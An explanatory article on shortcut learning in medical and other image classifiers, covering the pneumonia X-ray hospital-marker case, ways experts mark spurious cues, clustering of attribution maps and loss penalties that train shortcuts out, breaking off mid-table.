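# Retraining a model on expert-labelled shortcut errors, and how well the corrections generalise

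## What a shortcut is and why correct answers can hide it

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" to a chest X-ray. Developers train it with an algorithm that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels people have attached to a large set of examples. The algorithm optimises only for agreement with the labels, so if some incidental feature of the training images tends to appear with the disease, a classifier can score well by using that feature and making little use of the lungs. Researchers call relying on such a feature a shortcut. One remedy is to have experts mark the cases, image regions or patterns where a model takes a shortcut, and then train the model further on their marks.

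### A hospital marker on an X-ray

A well-known example comes from pneumonia screening. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and kept images from a third, in Indiana, for testing. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Radiology technicians place a small metal token in the corner of the picture to show left and right, and the tokens often differ between sites. Anyone who recognises a site's token can therefore identify the hospital and use its pneumonia rate to make a good guess at the diagnosis.

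Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the pictures, gave an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone. The pooled score was higher than the score within either hospital, which makes sense if much of it came from telling the hospitals apart.

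The evidence about the metal token is less direct than later retellings suggest. Zech and colleagues found it with a separate network, which they had trained to identify the hospital and which was right on 99.95% of NIH images. They did not show that the pneumonia network relied on the token. Their experiments did show that networks use the hospital to predict pneumonia when that improves their scores. When they set the pneumonia rate to 5% at both training hospitals, a network scored 0.739 on those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When they set the rates to 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641.

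The token is a *cue*, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not what the task is about, and that may not correlate with it elsewhere. The *core feature* is the one the task should depend on, here the signs of infection in the lung. A *shortcut* is a model's rule that uses a cue to predict the label. A dataset can contain a cue that a given model never uses, in which case the model has no shortcut based on that cue.

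Whether a feature counts as a cue depends on the task. For a program that sorts X-rays by hospital, the token would be the core feature. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also separates cues by where they come from. Some arise from the way people assemble a dataset, as when Zech and colleagues pooled data from two hospitals with very different patients. Others exist in the world, such as the link between collapsed lungs and the chest drains doctors insert to treat them. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. That network is weaker on untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

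Newer and larger models also rely on shortcuts. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model prompted to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. "Wiring" was among the most important concepts for the model in this task. The wires were pacemaker leads and heart-monitor leads, which show that a doctor already suspected illness.

### The arithmetic of a hidden shortcut

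In a simplified version of the X-ray case, half of 1,000 training images come from patients with pneumonia, and a hospital marker appears on nearly all of the pneumonia images and few of the others. The classifier has learned one rule, which is to label images with the marker as pneumonia and images without it as healthy.

| Group | Images | Correct under the marker rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
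| Pneumonia, marker | 490 | 490 | 100% |
| Pneumonia, no marker | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Healthy, marker | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Healthy, no marker | 490 | 490 | 100% |

The rule gets 980 images right, or 98%, without using any information from the lungs. Each row of the table is a *group*, the set of all examples with the same label and the same state of the cue. The two groups of ten are *minority groups*, in which the cue and the label don't pair as they usually do. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group where the model does worst, which here is 0%. *Average group accuracy*, which counts each group equally, is 50%.

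A classifier that bases its diagnosis on the lungs and is right 90% of the time in every group is a much better diagnostic tool than one that relies on the shortcut. But a developer who picks the model with the higher overall accuracy will reject it.

Developers normally guard against unexpected failures with a validation set, which is made up of examples they hold back from training. It gives no protection against a shortcut if it comes from the same source as the training data. A validation set of 200 images would contain about 98, 2, 2 and 98 images from the four groups, and the marker rule would score 98% again. Delzer and Bender (2026) stress this point in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, and add that validation is unreliable even for someone who knows which groups to look at, because minority examples are scarce. With two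 images in a group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

The failure appears when the pairing between the marker and pneumonia changes. The rule's accuracy drops to 50% at a hospital that puts the marker on half of its pneumonia images and half of its healthy ones. If a hospital never uses the marker, the rule labels every patient there healthy.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

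A reviewer who compares the classifier's 1,000 predictions with the true diagnoses will accept 980 and reject 20, although all 1,000 rely on the marker. Relabelling the 20 rejected cases adds nothing, because they already have the correct label in the training set.

Sending the errors back has some use. In this simplified example every error is a minority example, and some methods give such errors extra weight in a second round of training. But a large network can memorise 20 such images individually and keep the marker rule for everything else. Delzer and Bender warn about this kind of overfitting. Real errors also include many that are unrelated to the cue.

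To catch the other 980, someone has to check how the model reached its answers as well as whether they are correct. The usual tool is an *attribution map*, which gives each part of an input a score estimating how much it contributed to the prediction. A heatmap of these scores on an X-ray might highlight the lower left lung, or the marker in the corner.

*Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) used such maps to sort predictions by whether the answer was correct and whether the reason for it was sound. The network labelled the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. Three people judged the maps for 750 test photographs and decided by majority vote. They counted a map as reasonable if the highlighted area held enough detail to classify the person and contained nothing unrelated, such as a bicycle. The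 table gives their counts beside the X-ray equivalents.

| | Right reason | Wrong reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Finds infection in the lung and reports pneumonia (306 photographs) | Finds the marker and reports pneumonia in a patient who has it (310) |
| **Wrong answer** | Uses the lung but misses a faint shadow (33) | Finds the marker and reports pneumonia in a healthy patient (101) |

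The network classified 616 photographs correctly, an accuracy of 82%, but about half of those correct answers came with an unreasonable map. Checking the labels alone would have flagged 101 of the 411 unreasonable maps, about a quarter.

These numbers need some caution because an attribution map is an estimate. A highlighted bicycle does not prove that the bicycle changed the answer, so the 310 are better read as suspected shortcuts than as proven ones. A *cue-swap test* gives more direct evidence. It changes only the cue in an input and records whether, or how far, the prediction moves. If pasting the marker onto a healthy patient's X-ray changes the output to "pneumonia", the classifier uses the marker.

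Researchers can also remove the core feature and test how well a model still performs. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) blacked out a box around the lungs, trained and tested networks on what remained, and still got an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the X-ray view reached 0.60. Networks trained on whole images did better when tested on images with the lungs removed than on images with only the lungs left in. Pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, so it is hard to see what legitimate evidence the networks could have used.

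### Why training finds cues

Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how far the predictions are from the labels, and a model can lower it by using any feature that predicts the label. The developer supplies images and labels but no definition of pneumonia. This explains why a model can learn a shortcut, but not why models so often prefer one when the core feature is also present and predicts the label better.

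Much of the answer is that cues are often simpler. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, put this in terms of data compression. They model training as a choice of the rule with the lowest total cost,

cost = L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per label that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A complicated core rule beats a simple cue rule only when N is larger than the difference in L divided by the difference in D.

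In the marker example, a rule that puts 98% probability on whatever the marker suggests needs about 0.14 bits per image to encode the labels (−0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02). A rule that reads the lungs perfectly would need none. Over 1,000 images the lung rule therefore saves about 141 bits, roughly eighteen typed characters, and it gives the shorter total description only if it takes fewer than 141 bits more to describe than the marker rule. This seems very unlikely for a network that starts with no knowledge of anatomy. With 100,000 images in the same proportions, the saving grows to about 14,100 bits.

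Marty and colleagues tested the idea on coloured handwritten digits and found that networks moved from one feature to another in the order the theory predicts. However, more data does not reliably prevent shortcuts. The theory predicts that, past a certain amount of data, the learner will also pick up complicated cues, such as a bank of watermarks that it must memorise, because their benefit then outweighs their added complexity.

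A shortcut can also persist because the network learns it first. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a small network whose true label depends on whether two binary features differ (the core feature), while a third feature, the cue, matches the label in almost every example. They proved that the network learns the cue first, and exponentially fast. Once the network uses the cue to get the majority of examples comfortably right, those examples have little further effect on training, and the core feature stays suppressed. Accuracy approaches 100% on this majority and 0% on the minority where the cue and label disagree, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the core feature if the cue were absent.

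The proof requires the minority share to shrink towards zero as the inputs get larger. For a fixed minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature but doesn't forget the cue. Learning the core feature may therefore not be enough to remove a shortcut.

Factors other than simplicity probably matter too. Experiments and theory in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) indicate that a feature's availability, roughly how easily a network can extract it, can outweigh how well it predicts the label. If the core feature is noisy, the cue may also be the better predictor in the data at hand.

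### From Clever Hans to retraining

Researchers often call shortcut use the Clever Hans effect, after a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a foot. In experiments described in *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When shown number cards, Hans tapped the correct number 98% of the time if the questioner knew it and 8% if not. He got 29 out of 31 sums right when the questioner knew the answer and 3 out of 31 when nobody did. In trials with large blinders, Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He was responding to a slight, involuntary upward jerk of the questioner's head when the count was complete.

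In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) proposed a general way to train shortcuts out of a model, building on earlier work in which annotators supplied reasons along with labels. They called a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and right for the right reasons only if its rules also generalise well and fit what experts know. In one test, they used images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in a corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. To prevent this, they let experts mark parts of the input as irrelevant and penalised the model for using them.

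Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, made this interactive. The program shows a prediction with an explanation, the user points out a cue that should not have mattered, and an algorithm turns this feedback into *counterexamples*, which are additional training examples in which the cue no longer agrees with the label. Gao and colleagues later had an annotator redraw the attribution maps directly.

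Methods of this kind commonly *fine-tune* a finished model, meaning they continue its training on new or selected data. For the X-ray classifier, a radiologist might circle the marker wherever the attribution map highlights it, and the developer would then train the classifier further on those images. The circle is an *expert mark*, a person's judgement that a prediction, region, edited example or pattern shows the model relying on a cue. A *correction* is further training that uses such marks to reduce that reliance.

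Anyone who corrects a classifier this way needs to know whether the correction carries over to new data, such as X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training images. They also need to know whether the classifier has stopped using the shortcut or has only stopped making the errors that the radiologist labelled.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) argues that testing on outside data is not enough to show that a model relies on pathology. Some cues, such as chest drains, are also present at the new hospital, so a model can keep using them there. Removing the marked cue may not be enough either. In the NIH images that Zech and colleagues examined, about 36 of 49 regions were each sufficient, on average, to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. A classifier that has stopped using the token could still identify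 the hospital from many other parts of the image. The effect of a correction therefore depends on its *coverage*, the set of the model's shortcuts that it addresses, and a radiologist can circle only the visible ones.

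## What experts mark, and what they cannot see

In most correction methods that rely on experts, a program picks a case, shows the expert the model's prediction with an explanation of it, collects the expert's judgement and updates the model. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) names these steps Select, Explain, Obtain and Revise.

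### One pass through the loop

Teso and Kersting wrote the loop out as an algorithm. For the X-ray classifier, one pass would go like this:

1. **Select.** The program takes an image from a pool that the radiologist has not yet reviewed.
2. **Explain.** The classifier predicts "pneumonia", and a separate method estimates which parts of the image led to that answer. Teso and Kersting used LIME, which switches parts of the input on and off, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The parts with non-zero weights form the explanation.
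3. **Obtain.** The radiologist looks at the image, the prediction and the explanation. If the prediction is wrong, she supplies the right label. If it is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, she points that out.
4. **Revise.** The program converts her answer into training material, retrains the classifier and picks the next image. It stops when the budget of questions runs out or the classifier is good enough.

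In step 3, the radiologist can strike out only the parts that the explanation lists, and Teso and Kersting capped the length of that list to keep it readable. If the hospital marker has a real influence but one too small to make the list, she can't reject it.

### Five kinds of mark

The loop leaves open what the expert hands back. The table applies five possibilities to the X-ray example.

| Mark | The radiologist's task | What the training procedure receives |
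|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a prediction | Say whether this "pneumonia" rests on the marker | A yes or no for one prediction |
| Mask | Circle the marker | The pixels that should not affect the answer |
| Cue label | Say whether the image contains a marker | The image's group, once combined with the diagnosis |
| Verdict on an edited image | Confirm that painting out the marker leaves the diagnosis unchanged | Two images that should get the same answer |
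| Verdict on a cluster | Say whether 200 predictions that all depend on the corner have a sound basis | The same flag for all 200 images |

**A verdict on a prediction** is quick. In *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, readers labelled 1,344 chest X-rays in 2.3 hours on average, or about six seconds each. They judged only the image, so a verdict that also requires studying a heatmap would take longer. The verdict provides little information for retraining because it doesn't identify the cue or its location. If the prediction was correct, the image's label needs no change, but the training procedure can give the image a different weight or drop it.

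**A mask** adds the location but takes longer to make. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe marking regions by hand as very time-consuming, and note that the NIH collection has hand-drawn boxes around abnormalities for only 880 of its roughly 112,000 images. Circling a metal token should be easier than outlining a disease. Friedrich and colleagues similarly say that people generally find it harder to identify the right region than a wrong one. They add that rewarding a model for using the right region does not ensure that it ignores the cue.

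For text, a mask is a list of words. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes EluciDebug, a program that sorts email into work and personal messages. It shows users the words behind each decision and lets them reduce the weight of irrelevant ones.

Masks work poorly for cues that can't be marked separately from the rest of the image. An expert cannot circle the overall brightness of an X-ray. A chest drain lies on top of the lung, so a mask over the drain also covers tissue that the classifier should use. The heatmap that prompts the mask is also limited, because it shows where the model placed importance but not why, as Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*. A bright patch over the lower chest could mean that the model relied on the drain or on the collapsed lung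 beneath it.

**A cue label** describes the image, so annotators can assign it without looking at the model, and for some cues they don't need to be doctors. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023), two people without medical training studied guides to chest tubes and then checked 3,709 X-rays for drains. The researchers kept the 3,543 images on which both were certain. Their best drain detector trained on these labels reached an AUC of about 0.92 on the non-experts' test labels and 0.90 on a radiologist's held-out labels.

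A detector of this kind can label the rest of a dataset. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained one on a labelled subset of CheXpert, a large public X-ray collection, and ran it over all the frontal images. The detector's AUC was 0.84 on a test set of only 60 images, so the study kept only images with very high or very low scores. This removes many labelling errors, but it probably also favours images in which the drain is obvious. A cue label does not show whether the classifier uses the drain, and experts can label drains only if someone has thought to look for them.

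**A verdict on an edited image** does provide evidence about the classifier, because it builds on a cue-swap test, done here by painting out the marker. The radiologist confirms that the edit left the signs of disease unchanged. Such edits may also be easier to understand than heatmaps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts understood a model better from altered images that changed its answer than from either of two kinds of heatmap.

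Beckh and colleagues name making small but plausible edits as one of the main difficulties. Covering a token in a dark corner takes seconds, but removing a drain without altering the lung behind it is hard, and a clumsy edit can leave a new cue. The result also gives no information about cues that the edit did not change.

**A verdict on a cluster** applies one judgement to many images, so it takes the least effort per image of the five kinds of mark. It depends on software that groups predictions by their apparent reasons. For all five kinds, it matters which predictions experts review.

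### Which cases reach the expert

In Teso and Kersting's loop, when a prediction is wrong, the user corrects only the label and does not have to comment on the explanation, even though it must be wrong too. All the marks that identify cues therefore come from correct predictions, so a team that reviews only mistakes collects none. In the simplified dataset, that team would skip the 490 images in which the classifier correctly identified pneumonia by relying on the marker.

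Half of the correct answers would not help the team either, at least with masks. These are the other 490 cases, healthy patients whose X-rays have no marker. The classifier labels them healthy because the corner is empty, so the radiologist has nothing to circle.

Many interactive programs choose which cases the expert is asked about, usually those the model is least certain of. Teso and Kersting observe that this favours cases the model is likely to get wrong. But a classifier with a strong shortcut will often be confident when the cue is present, so selecting cases by uncertainty tends to miss the predictions that need marking.

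Random selection avoids that bias, and Friedrich and colleagues used it for all six methods they compared, but it is inefficient for rare cues. If a cue appears in a share *p* of the images, the chance that *n* random images all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a cue in 1% of images, a random sample of 100 images will not include it 37% of the time. EluciDebug instead lets users pick the cases, so the selection depends on what catches their attention, which is likely to be mistakes.

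### Grouping predictions by their reasons

Delzer and Bender point out that no number of separately inspected heatmaps establishes that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced a way to examine a whole dataset, which they called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It works as follows:

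1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest. Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction score backwards through the model and divides it among the pixels, so that the pixel scores add up to the prediction.
2. Shrink all the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the heatmaps are to one another. One common formula for heatmaps *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ is exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²), which is close to 1 for near-identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets how fast the similarity falls. Spectral clustering then treats the maps as points in a network, with similarities as the strength of the links, and divides the network where the links are weak.
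4. Estimate how many groups there are. The algorithm builds a matrix from the link strengths and computes its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that reflect the network's structure. If the maps fell into *k* groups with no links between them, exactly *k* eigenvalues would be zero. In real data, *k* small eigenvalues followed by a jump suggest *k* fairly distinct groups.
5. Show the groups to a person, who decides which of them reflect a sound reason.

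Because the algorithm groups heatmaps and not images, two very different photographs land together if the same area drove both predictions.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to an older kind of image classifier and a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier's "horse" predictions fell into four groups. One depended on the horse and rider, one on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two on a photographer's source tag that appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures. The researchers confirmed the finding with a cue-swap test. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

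Removing the tag hardly changed the output of a neural network trained on the same photographs. In that network, SpRAy's clustering found a different cue, the padding that the software had added to make the photographs square. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had already checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing it. The shortcut was real, because changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

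The source tag formed two groups because it sits in a different place in portrait and landscape pictures. An expert who rejects one group leaves the other untouched. The same could happen with X-ray tokens that technicians place sometimes by the left shoulder and sometimes by the right. Any image the algorithm puts in the wrong group also gets the wrong flag.

A large dataset may produce more groups than anyone wants to inspect. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy with scores that rank classes and groups by how sharply they separate, so an expert can start with the most suspicious. A sharp separation is only a hint of a shortcut, since the pictures of horses with riders also formed their own group.

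### How far annotators agree

Experts also disagree with one another. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. When experts outline regions, researchers use the overlap ratio, which is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover.

Cheplygina and colleagues compared their non-experts' tube labels with those in PadChest, another public dataset. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues had five radiologists read the same 59 X-rays in one round and the same 50 in another.

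| What people marked | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Tracheostomy tube present (non-experts against dataset) | Kappa | 0.91 |
| Chest drain present (non-experts against dataset) | Kappa | 0.72 |
| Support device present (five radiologists) | Kappa | 0.77, then 0.47 |
| Collapsed lung present (five radiologists) | Kappa | 0.55, then 0.62 |
| Outline of an enlarged heart (five radiologists) | Overlap | 0.75 in both rounds |
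| Outline of consolidated lung tissue (five radiologists) | Overlap | 0.36, then 0.37 |

Visible objects are usually easier to agree on than diseases, but not always. The radiologists' agreement on support devices (medical hardware) fell in the second round, even though they had discussed their differences and received written instructions between rounds. The outlines in the table are of disease. Experts should agree more closely on sharp-edged objects such as metal tokens, although neither study measured this.

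The diagnoses can be less certain than the cues. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts reviewed 120 images from each of two large collections whose labels came from software that reads radiology reports. Each expert agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. For collapsed lung, agreement ranged from 20% to 40%. Some of this disagreement may arise because a collapsed lung can be hard to see on a frontal X-ray. Uncertain diagnoses affect corrections because an image's group depends on both its diagnosis and its cue.

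Small error rates do the most damage in minority groups. Suppose annotators misjudge the marker's presence in 2% of the simplified dataset. About 10 of the 490 pneumonia images with a marker would then move into the group of pneumonia images without one, which has only 10 genuine members. About half of the examples the training procedure treats as most informative would be mislabelled.

A common safeguard is to have two people label every example. For *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), two students independently checked images for chest drains, reviewed the ones they disagreed on, and discarded any they could not resolve. This makes the labels more consistent but removes difficult images, and it does not help with a cue that neither person thought to look for.

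### Cues the expert did not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations reveal spurious cues. They planted one of three cues in the training images for a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and recognising dog breeds.

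To check what each model had learned, they added the cue to images the model had placed in other classes. They counted a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue. They then compared heatmaps from four methods with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. On their similarity scale, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak and scores above 0.75 are high.

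For bone-age models that relied on the tag, the heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81, so someone who looked at tagged images would probably notice the problem. For models that relied on blur, the heatmaps scored 0.13 to 0.21. A bright tag in a heatmap was also poor evidence that the model used the tag. On tagged dog pictures, maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.71 to 0.88, and maps from models that ignored it scored 0.73 to 0.81.

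A reviewer who does not know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heatmaps of such images do not reveal the shortcut, though their numbers are less clear-cut. On untagged hand X-rays, three of the four methods produced maps that differed between normal and tag-reliant models, with similarity scores of only 0.35 to 0.39. But a reviewer normally has just one model and no clean copy for comparison.

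They also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy), and warned only some participants about possible cues. One group saw heatmaps, another saw scores for named concepts, such as the tag, and a third saw the training images that most influenced a prediction. A control group saw only predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
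|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations rated the shortcut model 3, one point lower than people who saw none. The explanations had some effect, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Only participants with both a warning and concept scores gave a lower rating. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues, and it proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation on that task. Even if an explanation does reveal a cue, a person still has to notice it there.

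About half of the 200 participants had never trained a model, and none had to judge an X-ray. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI models, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, and the heatmaps for these models highlighted bones instead of lungs. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points from a baseline of about 73%, and adding heatmaps did not restore it.

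The clinicians were diagnosing patients, not auditing a model, so experts asked directly whether a prediction rests on a cue may do better. Explanations can help with diagnosis. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looking for lung lesions averaged 83.8% balanced accuracy with explanations and 79.1% without, but the experiment did not test whether they could spot a shortcut.

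### Cues nobody can see

Some cues are invisible even to a person who suspects they are there. A camera's lens and settings leave faint traces in a photograph's pixels, as does JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied whether vision encoders, networks that turn images into numerical features for other programs, use these traces to recognise what a picture shows.

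Researchers assigned each class in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They then compressed a chosen share of the training images with their class's combination and the rest with a random one. As that share rose, the trained network's accuracy on the original test images fell, slightly at low shares and sharply at high ones. Its accuracy rose on test images compressed by the same scheme, which showed that it had learned to recognise objects partly by how their images were compressed.

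Similar patterns occur without anyone planting them. In a set of about 40 million captioned web images with camera records, football pictures tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Stojnić and colleagues drew three training sets of 6.4 million images each, with a stronger than normal, normal or weaker link between topic and camera settings. Camera differences interfered most with recognising content in networks trained on the set with the strongest link. These links are much weaker in ordinary ImageNet, and the network they trained on it showed only mild effects.

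They did not test medical images. But hospitals use different equipment and software, and such traces could help explain why Zech and colleagues' network could identify a hospital from most regions of an X-ray.

A radiologist cannot mask a compression trace or recognise it in a heatmap, but software can label it. Stojnić and colleagues recompressed images with known settings and used those settings as labels to train an extra layer that made the JPEG information harder to recover from an encoder's features. The layer also reduced sensitivity to unlabelled traces, including those left by the camera, while recognition of the images' content stayed the same or improved slightly.

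## Penalising the use of features marked as irrelevant

The most direct way to use an expert's mask is to add a term to the training loss that penalises the model for responding to the marked pixels. Ross and colleagues proposed a penalty of this kind, and many later methods keep its form but measure the response differently.

### The objective

Their loss has three parts:

L = −Σₙ log pₙ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × g_nd)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

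The first part is the ordinary prediction loss, where pₙ is the probability the model gives to the correct label of image n. In the second part, A_nd is 1 if the expert marked pixel d of image n as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The *input gradient*, g_nd, measures how strongly the sum of the log-probabilities of all the classes responds to a slight change in that pixel. The third part keeps the model's internal numbers, θ, small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third parts count.

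For an image without a mask, every A_nd is 0 and the penalty disappears, so experts don't have to mark the whole dataset. The penalty is also soft, so if a radiologist's circle overlaps some lung, the model can still use that tissue where doing so improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

### A model with two features

To see how this works, suppose each X-ray consists of two numbers. The first, x_L, is +1 if the lungs look infected and −1 if they don't. The second, x_M, is +1 if the hospital marker is present and −1 if it isn't. The label y is +1 for pneumonia and −1 for healthy, with equal numbers of each. x_L matches the label in 90% of images and x_M matches it in 98%, and their errors are independent.

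The model computes a score, s = w_L x_L + w_M x_M, and reports pneumonia if s is positive. The gradient of the score with respect to the marker is w_M in every image. With squared error as the prediction loss and no third part, training therefore minimises

average of (y − s)² + λ w_M².

The penalty shrinks the marker's weight. The minimum is at w_M = 0.346 / (0.410 + λ) and w_L = 0.8 − 0.768 w_M.

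| λ | Lung weight | Marker weight | Feature that decides | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.84 | Marker | 98% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.57 | Marker | 98% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.25 | Lungs | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.03 | Lungs | 90% | 90% |

As the marker's weight falls, the lung weight rises, because the prediction loss still rewards correct answers and the lungs are the only other evidence the model can use. The lungs influence the diagnosis more than the marker does once λ passes about 0.35. At λ = 1 the marker no longer changes any diagnosis, but it still shifts the score, so a cue-swap test that recorded only the diagnosis would miss this remaining influence.

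The table also shows why λ is hard to choose. A validation set with the same marker would favour λ = 0. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) recommends raising λ₁ until the prediction loss and the penalty are about the same size. In Ross's experiments, an error of a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value left the model guessing at random. With a suitable value, the digit classifier's accuracy when the grey patches were random rose from 55% to 96%, the same as the network reached on ordinary digits.

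### Other ways to measure the response

Unlike a linear model's gradient, which is the same everywhere, a neural network's gradient varies from image to image and can be noisy, so researchers have tried other attributions in its place.

**Grad-CAM** works on the network's last convolutional layer, which holds a coarse grid of detected patterns. It weights each pattern's map by that pattern's average gradient, adds the maps together and keeps the positive values. Penalising this map takes little compute, but a small marker may share a grid cell with tissue that the model should use.

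**Influence functions** estimate how changing a pixel in a training image would alter the trained model. A penalty based on them therefore also targets what the model learns from the marked pixels. This penalty is slow to compute because it requires second derivatives.

**Contextual decomposition** splits the model's output, layer by layer, into the part due to the marked region and the rest. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) penalises the first part. The region gets a single score, which suits a cue made of many pixels that mean little individually. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that each type of layer needs its own decomposition rule, so the method may not work on some architectures, including attention-based ones.

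An expert can also mark the relevant region, and training can reward the model for using it. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) applied this method, called HINT, to models that answer questions about pictures or write captions. Question-answering models often guess from the wording of the question. With human attention maps for 6% of the training data, HINT beat the leading alternatives on tests designed to expose that habit.

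Ross chose to penalise the wrong region because nobody knows in advance how large the right region's gradient should be. In the two-feature model, a strong reward for using the lungs works only if the target for the lung weight is high enough, and even then the marker keeps some weight. With a target of 0.3, the marker weight settles at 0.73 and the marker still determines every prediction. Raising the target to 0.8 lowers the marker weight to 0.35, and the lung feature then determines the predictions.

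### The comparison by Friedrich and colleagues

Friedrich and colleagues tested all of these variants side by side in 2022, along with a method that adds counterexamples. They used three datasets:

- **DecoyMNIST** is the set of digits with grey corner squares that Ross and colleagues used, with 60,000 training images.
- **DecoyFMNIST** has the same squares on pictures of clothing.
- **ISIC19** has about 21,000 photographs of benign and malignant skin lesions. Some include coloured patches beside the lesion, which nobody added for the experiment. The researchers removed images with patches from the test set.

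The masks used for the penalties covered the known cue, and those used for the reward covered the digit, garment or lesion. In the main experiment, every training image had a mask, and the extra loss applied from the start of training. The table gives the average test accuracy over five runs, and the training time on DecoyMNIST.

| Training | DecoyMNIST | DecoyFMNIST | ISIC19 | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
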